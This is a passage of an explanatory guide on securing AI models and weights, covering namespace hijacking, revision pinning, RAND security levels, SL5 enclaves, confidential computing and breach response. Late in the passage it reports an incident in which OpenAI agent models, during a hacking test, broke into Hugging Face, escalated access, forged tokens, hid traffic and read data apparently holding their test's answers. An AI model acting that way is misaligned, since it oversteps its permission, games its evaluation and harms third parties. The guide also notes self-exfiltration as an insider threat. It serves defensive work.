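A correct model name can still lead to a malicious file if the name has a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could re-register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old account and model names, and every program that requested the model by name would receive the attacker's version. Image datasets carry a similar risk when a domain that hosts their images lapses, because downloaders receive whatever the domain's new owner puts there.

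When an attacker registers a deleted account's name, the takeover is harder to notice if the model had already moved to another account. Suppose one company buys another, transfers its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so customers' programs keep working and nobody updates them. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same programs load the attacker's model.

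Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that offered models from accounts that no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed the models, the code gave them access to the machines running the models. They later removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register.

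Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for orphaned models and blocked their deployment. This protects Vertex AI customers, but not a small company whose own script uses an old model name.

### Pinning a revision and keeping a mirror

A loading script that specifies only a model's name usually downloads the latest version. Pinning means adding the identifier of one exact revision, a long code that the hub's version-control system computes from the files and their history. If an attacker takes over the name, the new repository won't contain that revision, so the download fails instead of delivering the attacker's model. The engineer has to use the full identifier rather than a label such as "main", because the publisher can move a label to a different version.

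Pinning also protects against publishers who turn hostile later. In the Mir2k case that Düzgün reported, anyone who had pinned the first version would not have received the later template. Pinning does not help if the engineer chose a counterfeit model in the first place. The engineer also has to pin any models that the chosen model depends on, because an adapter's configuration normally gives its base model by name, and an attacker could take over that name too.

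With an internal mirror, the engineers copy the checked revision to the company's own storage, and every server loads it from there. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend mirroring the files after scanning and verifying them. The mirror still works if the hub is offline or the publisher deletes the model. However, anyone who can write to the mirror can affect every server at once, so only the publishing program should have that permission.

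Both methods also block good changes. If the publisher discovers poisoned training data and releases a clean model, the company will keep using the old one. If the hub removes a malicious model, the copy in the mirror stays. Pinned software has the same problem, and old pins were probably one reason people kept downloading vulnerable versions of Transformers after the fix.

The company can limit the delay by reviewing its pins on a schedule. With a monthly review, a fix would wait about 15 days on average. Automatic updates would remove the delay, but they would also have delivered Mir2k's new template on the day it appeared. A monthly review seems reasonable for model files, which seldom need urgent fixes. Software packages need faster attention, so someone should subscribe to their security notices. Each new revision has to pass the same intake checks as the first.

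### Quantum-resistant signatures

The NSA and its partner agencies ask organisations to use quantum-resistant signature standards for datasets that affect a model's weights. Most current signatures use RSA or elliptic-curve methods such as ECDSA, which *Sentry* (2025) cites as one method Sigstore can use. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, and its owner could then sign a poisoned dataset in the publisher's name. Datasets can stay in use for a decade or more, so a signature made today may have to resist attacks from the computers of the 2030s.

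Protecting encrypted transfers against quantum computers is more urgent than protecting signatures in one respect, because an attacker can record the company's customer records in transit now and decrypt them once a suitable quantum computer exists, but can't go back and fool a signature check that the company has already made. The guidance recommends TLS with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption. AES-256 alone is not enough, because the two computers first have to agree on the AES key, and the usual ways of doing that are vulnerable to a quantum computer. ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, can replace them.

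NIST published two signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, at the same time. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer as a basis for signatures.

Rainbow, a different kind of method, was one of three signature finalists in the competition that produced ML-DSA. Cryptographers had studied it since 2005. In 2022, Ward Beullens found a way to calculate a private key for its weakest proposed version in about a weekend on an ordinary laptop, and NIST did not choose Rainbow.

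The attack on Rainbow is a good reason to avoid candidates that haven't become standards, and to be less confident that years of review will find every flaw. It doesn't show that ML-DSA is weak, since ML-DSA relies on lattices, not the systems of equations Rainbow used. The attack also favours using SLH-DSA to sign models. SLH-DSA's signatures take up about 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 2 to 5 for ML-DSA. The extra size can be a problem for a website that sends a signature with every connection, but it makes no practical difference for a 140 GB model. A cautious publisher can sign the manifest with both SLH-DSA and an established method and tell users to require both signatures, so that an attacker would have to break two unrelated methods.

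### Interrupted downloads

If a 140 GB download stops halfway, most programs can request the remaining bytes instead of starting again. If the publisher replaces the file during the interruption, the resumed download may combine the first half of one version with the second half of another. The total size can still be correct, and the model might load and give strange answers. Pinning the revision prevents this, and checking the complete file's hash afterwards would detect it.

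Publishers usually split large models into several files, which makes a damaged copy quicker to repair. If a model consists of 28 files of 5 GB each and one file's hash doesn't match, an engineer can download that file again in 40 seconds on a gigabit connection.

### Sending files on a drive

Carrying files on a drive can be faster than sending them over the internet. If the company's office can upload only 20 megabits per second, the 140 GB checkpoint would take more than 15 hours to send, while an engineer could take it to another site by car in an hour.

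The engineers should encrypt the whole drive and send the password separately, for example by phone. If the drive disappears on the way, the company loses only a copy it can replace. The recipient should verify the signed manifest with a public key they already have, because encryption doesn't show whether someone swapped the files or the drive. They should also connect the drive to an isolated computer first, since a device that looks like a drive can act as a keyboard and type commands. The NSA advises securely erasing the drive before using it for anything else.

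### Sending customer records to a training service

If the company pays an outside service to fine-tune its model, TLS protects the e-mails only until they reach the service, whose staff and programs can then read them. The best protection is to send less, so the engineers can leave out everything the model doesn't need. They can mask any real names and addresses that remain, which means replacing them with realistic false ones. The NSA recommends masking where possible. The boiler model and the fault have to stay, because the chatbot learns from them.

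Masking free text is never perfect. If 50,000 e-mails contain three names each and the masking program catches 99% of them, 1,500 real names remain, so the company must still treat the file as personal data. If EU data protection law applies, the company needs a written contract with the service. The contract should state where the service will keep the data, who can see it, whether the service may train other models on it, and when it will delete the e-mails, checkpoints and logs.

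The engineers should upload the file using a link that expires and an address from the contract or the service's own site, not from an e-mail. The service can confirm the hash of the file it received. When the finished adapter comes back, the engineers should check it as they would any other outside model. If the contract terms are poor, they can fine-tune the model on their rented server instead, which keeps the records with a provider the company already uses.

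## Protecting secret model weights from theft

The heating company's language model is a fine-tuned copy of one that anyone can download, so most of what a thief would get from its weights is already public. A company that develops the most capable models and sells access to them has much more to lose. It keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send questions and receive answers without getting the weights themselves. If someone copies the weights, the company permanently loses control of the model.

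### Why weights are a special case

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, examines how developers could prevent this kind of theft. A leading model's weights are the product of expensive processors, large amounts of data and years of research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power and the architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

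The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Many of these, such as filters that check questions and answers and staff who close abusive customers' accounts, are separate from the weights. The model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training, but a thief can usually remove this behavior with a little fine-tuning.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. RAND counts one, or perhaps two, permanent leaks of leading models so far, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

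RAND considers a model's weights easier to protect than its architecture because the weight files for a leading model take up terabytes and few employees ever need to copy them. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it. Protecting the files does little to stop rivals from imitating a model by training another one on its answers, since this requires no access to the files.

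### Five levels of attacker and defence

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks on AI software, eavesdropping and similar access to networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people.

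The experts judged how feasible each attack was for five levels of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) to stop each level of attacker. The attackers' resources in the table come from a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which reprints the definitions.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
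|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, software updates, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; managed encryption keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
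| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption while the model runs; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

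Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The resources are for a single operation, and the leading states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. If one attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

The higher levels cost so much because they use more layers of protection. If each layer failed one time in ten, an attacker would get through two layers one time in 100, and through eight only once in 100 million. But this holds only if the layers fail independently. A dishonest administrator, or a flaw in software that several layers use, could defeat many of them at once. RAND also warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, guarding one server well is little help if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure one.

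These levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Known cases can't resolve this disagreement, because most of the best state operations never become public. RAND reasonably concludes that counting only discovered attacks would underestimate the threat.

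### A standard for the highest level

RAND outlined SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns that outline into detailed requirements. The draft is for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. This first version covers only work that organisations have to start years in advance, such as constructing buildings and ordering chips with the right security features.

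Under the standard, a company develops and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside this network are weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas that hold the weights and the few programs that need them. A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model writes the code outside the enclave. The code can run on the weights only after the company has tested and signed it. Nobody can write or edit code interactively inside an enclave.

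The rules for the surrounding network are looser. An AI model can write and run its own experiments there without full human review, as long as each experiment runs in a confined environment with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues included this exception because they expect AI systems to do much of the research at companies that need SL5.

The buildings would resemble those where governments handle secret intelligence, with double doors that admit one person at a time, shielding against radio signals, and no wireless devices. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times.

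The standard also covers threats that RAND's 2024 study left out, such as poisoned data. Anything from outside stays in a separate area until it passes automatic checks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing check reliably stops a skilled attacker, so an enclave could protect the weights from theft and still hold a model with a backdoor. They also treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider threat, but this version of the standard has no measures specifically for it.

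### Limiting how fast data can leave

Enclaves still have to send out results, and an intruder could try to send the weights along with them. The standard therefore requires hardware that physically limits the rate of outgoing data, because an intruder who takes over the software could switch off a software limit.

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabyte per second, it takes 11.6 days. The slower rate gives the security team much longer to notice the theft and disconnect the enclave before the thief has the whole model.

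| What the thief does | Data sent | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights with no limit in place | 1 TB | 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| Copies them through the limited connection | 1 TB | 1 MB per second | 11.6 days |
| First reduces each weight from 16 bits to 4 | 250 GB | 1 MB per second | 2.9 days |
| Also splits the file between four enclaves, each with its own limit | 250 GB | 4 MB per second | 17 hours |
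| Sends the full file but uses only a tenth of one limit, to avoid notice | 1 TB | 0.1 MB per second | 116 days |

A 4-bit copy of the model is usually slightly worse than the original, but a thief would probably accept that. A company with several enclaves should therefore set one combined limit for all of them, based on the smallest useful copy of the model. In this example, four enclaves would each need a limit of about 62 kilobytes per second to keep a 250 GB copy from leaving in under 11.6 days.

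The last row shows why monitoring is still worthwhile. If unusual traffic sets off an alarm, a thief can avoid detection only by using a small part of the available rate, which makes the theft much slower.

Whether such a limit is practical depends on how much text the model must produce. A token is about four bytes of text, so 1 MB per second allows 250,000 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second for each reply, a model could write 5,000 replies at once, which is enough for a research team. A public service writing a million replies at once would need 200 MB per second, and a thief using all of that capacity could copy a terabyte in 83 minutes.

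This difference may explain part of the disagreement among the experts RAND interviewed. Some called limits on output extremely useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Thiergart and colleagues write that for the limits to work, the weights have to be much larger than the output the company needs to send. They suggest ways to reduce the output, such as sending only the model's final answers without its reasoning. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, this would reduce the traffic by 90%.

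The limit also protects large models much better than small ones. At 1 MB per second, the heating company's 336 MB adapter would take less than six minutes to steal.

Legitimate transfers of large files are a harder problem. Developers copy weights to backups and other data centres, and training across several sites requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data. If a company exempts these transfers from the limit, a thief can try to use the same exemption. The standard allows no exceptions, so anything above the limit has to be moved on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites impossible, and list it as one of their main open questions. An employee could also steal the drives, since one that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket.

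### Keeping weights encrypted while the model runs

A limit on outgoing data only slows down a thief who can already read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to stop the thief from reading them, even in memory while the model runs. The chip has a protected area that even an intruder with administrator access to the server can't read. Software decrypts the weights only inside that area, and only after the chip has proved which chip it is and what software it is running, a process called attestation.

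The confidential computing company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for using attestation to control access to weights, called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers whose customers want to run a secret model on their own servers, where until now the developer could rely only on a contract. The process, which Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes, works roughly as follows:

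1. The customer's server asks a key broker, which controls access to the decryption key, for a random number that it can use only once.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs this hash, the random number and a new public key with a private key that is built into the chip.
3. The broker checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip whose certificate is still valid, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the developer has approved this software.
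4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the program on that chip can open it.

If the customer adds a single line of code to copy the weights, the hash changes and the broker does not release the key. The random number stops the customer from reusing a proof made before the change. The developer can also withdraw access later, although this won't recover a copy that someone has already extracted.

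OPAQUE released the manifest in September 2026 as a preview for developers. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 processor and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs both the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. Passing them shows that the code applies its rules as written, but a developer would still have to test the real hardware before trusting the system with a secret model.

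Confidential computing doesn't slow a model down much. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that, on an H100, it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models by almost nothing. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way into and out of the graphics processor. Large models slow down less because they spend most of their time calculating inside the processor. The bigger difficulties are probably buying suitable chips, adapting software, and diagnosing faults on a machine whose memory engineers can't inspect.

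The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Current chips still have security gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell processors rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in one chip can expose the other.

Chips also can't yet prevent what the standard calls composition attacks. For example, one approved operation might copy part of an array into a buffer, and another might send out the buffer's contents as a result. Both are harmless in normal use, but an intruder who controls the order of operations could combine them to send out the weights piece by piece. One remedy is for the chip to accept only approved sequences of operations. Another is to combine many small operations into a few larger ones and check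 that these can't leak data.

### Physical attacks on protected chips

Someone with physical access to the server can attack it in other ways. In autumn 2025, several research teams published attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the server. One attack, Battering RAM, worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, with an interposer that cost about $50 to build. Another, TEE.fail, worked on the newer DDR5 with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

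TEE.fail exploits the way servers encrypt their memory. If a program writes the same value to the same memory address twice, the encrypted result is the same. An attacker who records these repetitions while the chip signs something can work out the signing key. TEE.fail demonstrates this by extracting keys that Intel servers use for attestation, and shows how an attacker could use such keys to also bypass NVIDIA's protection.

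An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an ordinary computer look like a protected one, and a broker would send it the decryption key. Pogorelec notes that the Weight Custody Manifest has this limit, because a signature looks the same whether it comes from the real chip or from someone who has extracted its key. OPAQUE refers users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

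Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. This is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly wants protection from remote intruders, but it is a serious weakness for a developer who sends secret weights to a customer's own building, where the customer can open the server. The manifest is designed for servers in customers' buildings, so for now it will deter most customers but can't be relied on to stop one with technical skill and a strong motive. The SL5 standard requires both tamper-resistant chips and buildings that keep attackers away from them.

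### Employees and secrets that are not in a file

Guards don't keep out people who work in the building, and the experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that these insiders are a major risk. They disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights, but only through software that makes copying hard.

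Technical limits can't protect everything a company wants to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper to train. Such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model straight away, while stolen insights can improve every later model but take processors, data and skilled engineers to use.

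A company can't lock insights in an enclave, because its code, documents and messages contain them and its researchers know them. A 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would pass through a 1 MB per second limit in a hundredth of a second, and someone could also reveal the method in casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal insights. Six of these were not on the 2024 list, such as looking over an employee's shoulder or getting a former employee to talk.

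Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which applies least privilege to knowledge. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company draws up formal lists of who may know what, and at the fourth it encrypts each compartment separately. At the fifth, nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to accept travel restrictions and live on site. The limit on compartments would make research much harder, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas.

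A recent criminal case in San Francisco concerns conversations rather than files. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company installed a camera there, which filmed one of its engineers checking behind the television. Police arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors say he had been near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it, and had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

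OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting conversations, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

On 24 November, a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an electronic ankle tag, and the trial is due to begin in January. According to a defence motion quoted in 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation had ended.

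The court has not decided whether the engineer planted the device or why, so the case is not evidence of how often insiders try to steal from AI companies. A recording device was in the building, however, and measures such as enclaves and encrypted memory would not have stopped it from recording a meeting. Routine searches for unauthorised devices might have found it. RAND includes such searches from SL3 upwards for the premises where a company keeps its weights.

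### What companies and the EU have committed to

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta did not sign the code.

Each company that signed the chapter must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. Those attackers must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state, which is close to RAND's definition of SL3. The code lists measures for unreleased weights, including a register of every place the company stores them, encryption in storage and transit, confidential computing, and limits on output. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same goal. Models less capable than one anyone can download are exempt, which makes sense because stealing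 them would add little to what attackers already have.

Companies' policies differ. In February 2025, Google DeepMind adopted recommendations based on RAND's security levels, including SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 policy requires stronger security for models with "High" capabilities. If a model reaches the next category, "Critical", OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards.

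Anthropic introduced stricter security with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, including early limits on outgoing data. It said these measures should stop criminal groups and most insiders, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states from that claim.

It is harder to establish which level any company has reached. Most public evidence comes from companies' descriptions of their own security, and companies have good reasons to withhold details. In 2024, RAND's experts thought many organisations already had many of the measures in the lower levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5.

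Anthropic's description suggests that its measures were close to SL3 in 2025, with at least one feature from SL4. A single feature doesn't raise a company to the next level, because each of RAND's levels includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3, for example, requires suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. The researchers who entered Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 got in through outside software, so the company still had weaknesses in that area. The researchers did not reach the weights. SL2 to SL3 seems a reasonable guess for the leading companies, but outsiders can't confirm it without independent audits.

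### Whether SL5 is worth the cost

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that organisations could build SL5 facilities with proven technology. Its design is for data centres that only run trained models. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

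These two conclusions are compatible because running a finished model is much simpler than developing one. A data centre that only runs models can use the same approved software for months, whereas researchers constantly change their code and need direct access to the weights for much of their work. The newer report recommends run-only data centres for national security and emergency response, where users are few and can accept some inconvenience. The report is therefore good evidence that a government could protect a finished model, but weaker evidence that an AI company could do all its research at SL5.

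Restrictions on research would probably slow some kinds of work more than others. A team that tests ideas on small models could continue almost as before, because small models don't need an enclave. Interpretability researchers need the weights because they study what happens inside a model, and a ban on interactive coding would make it much harder for them to follow up an unexpected result. Much of their research is meant to make models safer, so a company that moves to SL5 should give their code priority in reviews.

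The dispute over SL5 depends on how much it would slow research and how much it would reduce the chance of theft. As a rough calculation, suppose SL5 slows research by 20%, losing the company 2.4 months of progress each year, and a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead over its rivals. Measured only in months of progress, SL5 would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of theft by more than 2.4 ÷ 9, or about 27 percentage points. If it slowed research by only 5%, a reduction of about 7 points would be enough. Nobody has reliable figures for either the slowdown or the chance of theft, so informed people can reasonably disagree about SL5.

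The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. If a thief used a stolen model for cyberattacks, most victims would have no connection to the company. A company that considers only its own losses will tend to choose less security than the public would want, which is a good argument for governments to share the cost. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and buildings. Companies may need government help to check staff in any case, since Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can investigate its employees well enough to find a foreign agent.

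NIST has started on part of this work. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes NIST's draft guidance, which analyses threats to AI data centres and proposes basic protections. These are useful to many more companies than SL5 is, but they won't stop a billion-dollar operation to steal weights.

Companies have to start preparing for SL5 before they are certain they need it, because secure buildings and chips take years to design. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology says that without a special effort, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. Preparing now seems sensible even for a company that doubts it will ever need SL5, since it can design a building with shielding and separate networks and adopt the stricter working rules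 only when a model justifies them.

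## Responding to a breach

Locked-down servers make a break-in less likely, but the heating company should still plan how it would respond to one. Its base model came from Hugging Face, which had a serious break-in in July 2026 and has since published an unusually detailed account of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in began with the malicious dataset files described earlier, which let an intruder read a processing worker's passwords and then run code on that worker. According to Hugging Face, the intruder then took over the whole server, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and clusters (groups of servers managed together), and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an AI agent system, which OpenAI (2026) later identified as its own models running in an internal test of their hacking abilities.

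According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and lost access on Monday 13 July. By late Saturday night they had administrator access to several clusters at once. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes this to a single stolen credential, for an account that someone had mistakenly given far too many permissions.

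Hugging Face discovered the break-in late, when a language model that sorts its security alerts connected several warning signs. According to noze, several security tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but nobody had raised their priority or connected them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. A company with two engineers needs a similar arrangement for weekends, even if it is only an agreement about who is on call.

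Hugging Face's investigators used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the breach, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have a model they can run on their own servers ready before an incident.

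The agents had scrambled much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after unscrambling the traffic. A company that replaced only the credentials that this search found would have left the other three-quarters working.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the break-in to the police, and advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

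### What the intruder read and what it could have changed

Hugging Face first announced the breach on 16 July, saying that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company was still checking whether this affected customers. On 27 July it published a full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

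Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an early version of the reconstruction, in which Hugging Face said the five datasets held solutions to the test the agents were taking. The next day the company revised this to say only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the test. noze's conclusion that the break-in did not affect customer data is too strong, because the five datasets belonged to customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset on the site.

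Early descriptions of the database also needed correcting. OpenAI first said that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that the agents read a smaller internal database that serves datasets, and that network restrictions kept them out of the hub's main one.

The agents could have changed more than they did. Dubach notes that they had permission to write to some of Hugging Face's source code and opened a stored secret containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the code. It also found that its published packages and container images (bundles of ready-to-run software) matched their expected hashes.

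The matching hashes are better evidence than the log search, which can miss whatever the logs didn't record. Hugging Face also found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Users who recorded a model's hash before July can check that model by comparing the recorded hash with the hash of the same revision on the hub today.

### Containing the intruder and replacing credentials

Suppose that on 26 March the heating company gets an alert about its data-cleaning program, which prepares customer records for training. The program's account has tried to open the 140 GB checkpoint, which the program never needs. The logs show connections to the program's server from an unfamiliar address since 3 March.

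The engineers disconnect the server from the network but leave it running until they have copied its memory and disk, because rebuilding it would destroy the evidence. They also stop all scheduled training and publishing, so that they don't train a new model on files they can't yet trust.

Next they cancel every credential that was on the server or reachable from it, whether or not the logs show that the credential was used. They should do this all at once. Aqua Security, which makes the security scanner Trivy, replaced its credentials over several days after a break-in. According to the blog pipebreach, the attackers used a still-active service account to create new tokens for themselves during those days.

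The engineers should start with administrator accounts and signing keys, because an intruder can use these to make more credentials. noze reports that at Hugging Face, the agents found a key for signing access tokens and used it to make their own valid tokens. Cancelling the stolen tokens would not have stopped them while that key still worked. If the heating company kept the key that signs its datasets and models on the hijacked server, it also has to stop trusting any signature made with that key since 3 March.

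### Comparing files with clean versions

In December 2024, a user helped to expose the mining code in the Ultralytics packages by comparing a package with its source code. The project's source code is public on GitHub, but most users install a finished package from PyPI. The two should contain the same Python files, but the user reported that the package for version 8.3.41 had extra code, which downloaded the mining program.

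The attackers had inserted the extra code while the project's automatic build system was making the package, so reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed it. A signature from that build system would still have been valid. The user found the code only by comparing the finished package with what should have gone into it.

The maintainers withdrew the package and published version 8.3.42 to replace it. But they built the replacement on the same, still compromised system, so it also contained the mining code. Two days later, the attackers published two more malicious versions using an old upload token that nobody had cancelled.

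To avoid the same mistake, the heating company's engineers set up a new server and install the cleaning program from code they have reviewed. They then list what the hijacked account could do. The account could read the raw customer records, so they must assume the attacker copied them unless reliable logs of outgoing traffic show otherwise. It could not change those records, but it could change the cleaned replies waiting for an engineer's approval.

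The hash of the March replies matches the company's signed record. However, the engineer signed that version on 5 March, two days after the intruder arrived, so the match shows only that nobody has changed the file since. The engineers therefore run the cleaning program again on the raw records and compare the new file with the signed one, line by line. Of 50,000 replies, 50 differ, and all 50 give the same wrong telephone number for refunds.

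This comparison works only if the cleaning program produces the same output every time. If it picks examples at random or uses a language model to correct spelling, thousands of harmless differences could hide the fifty that matter. The engineers can prevent this by saving the random seed and the exact version of every tool when they first create a dataset.

### Tracing the models built from a bad file

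Rebuilding the March replies won't repair the models that have already learned from them, so the engineers have to find every affected model.

If a breach altered a dataset, responders search the provenance record for the altered dataset's hash to find every training run that used that dataset. They mark the resulting models as suspect, then look for anything made from those models, such as fine-tuned versions, quantized copies and products. They repeat the search for each item they find until nothing new turns up.

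The search first finds the reply model, which the engineers fine-tuned on the March replies and which the company's chatbot has used since 9 March. It also finds a model that sorts incoming e-mails by urgency. The engineers did not train this model directly on the March replies, but they made it by training the reply model further on a separate set of labelled e-mails, so it inherited the affected weights.

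| Item | Made from | What the engineers do on 26 March | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| March replies | Raw records, through the hijacked cleaning program | Block all programs from reading them | Rebuild from the raw records and sign the result |
| Reply model | Base model and March replies | Roll back to January's version | Retrain from the base model on the rebuilt replies |
| Urgency model | Reply model and labelled e-mails | Withdraw it; staff sort the e-mails | Retrain from the new reply model |
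| Chatbot | Reply model | Run it on January's reply model | Switch to the new reply model after testing |

The engineers also have to trace what the models wrote. If the chatbot answers four refund questions a day, it gave the wrong number about 68 times in 17 days. Those answers are now in the company's e-mail archive, and the next export would include them in the training data as if staff had written them. The engineers can find them easily by searching the archive for the wrong number.

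The test data needs the same check. If the engineers set aside a tenth of the March replies for testing, about five of the altered replies are probably among them. A repaired model would then score lower for giving the correct number.

Without a provenance record, the engineers could ask every model for the refund number and see which ones get it wrong. This would work for the fifty replies, but not for a backdoor with a secret trigger. In that case they would have to treat every model trained since 3 March as suspect.

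### Rollback, retraining or withdrawal

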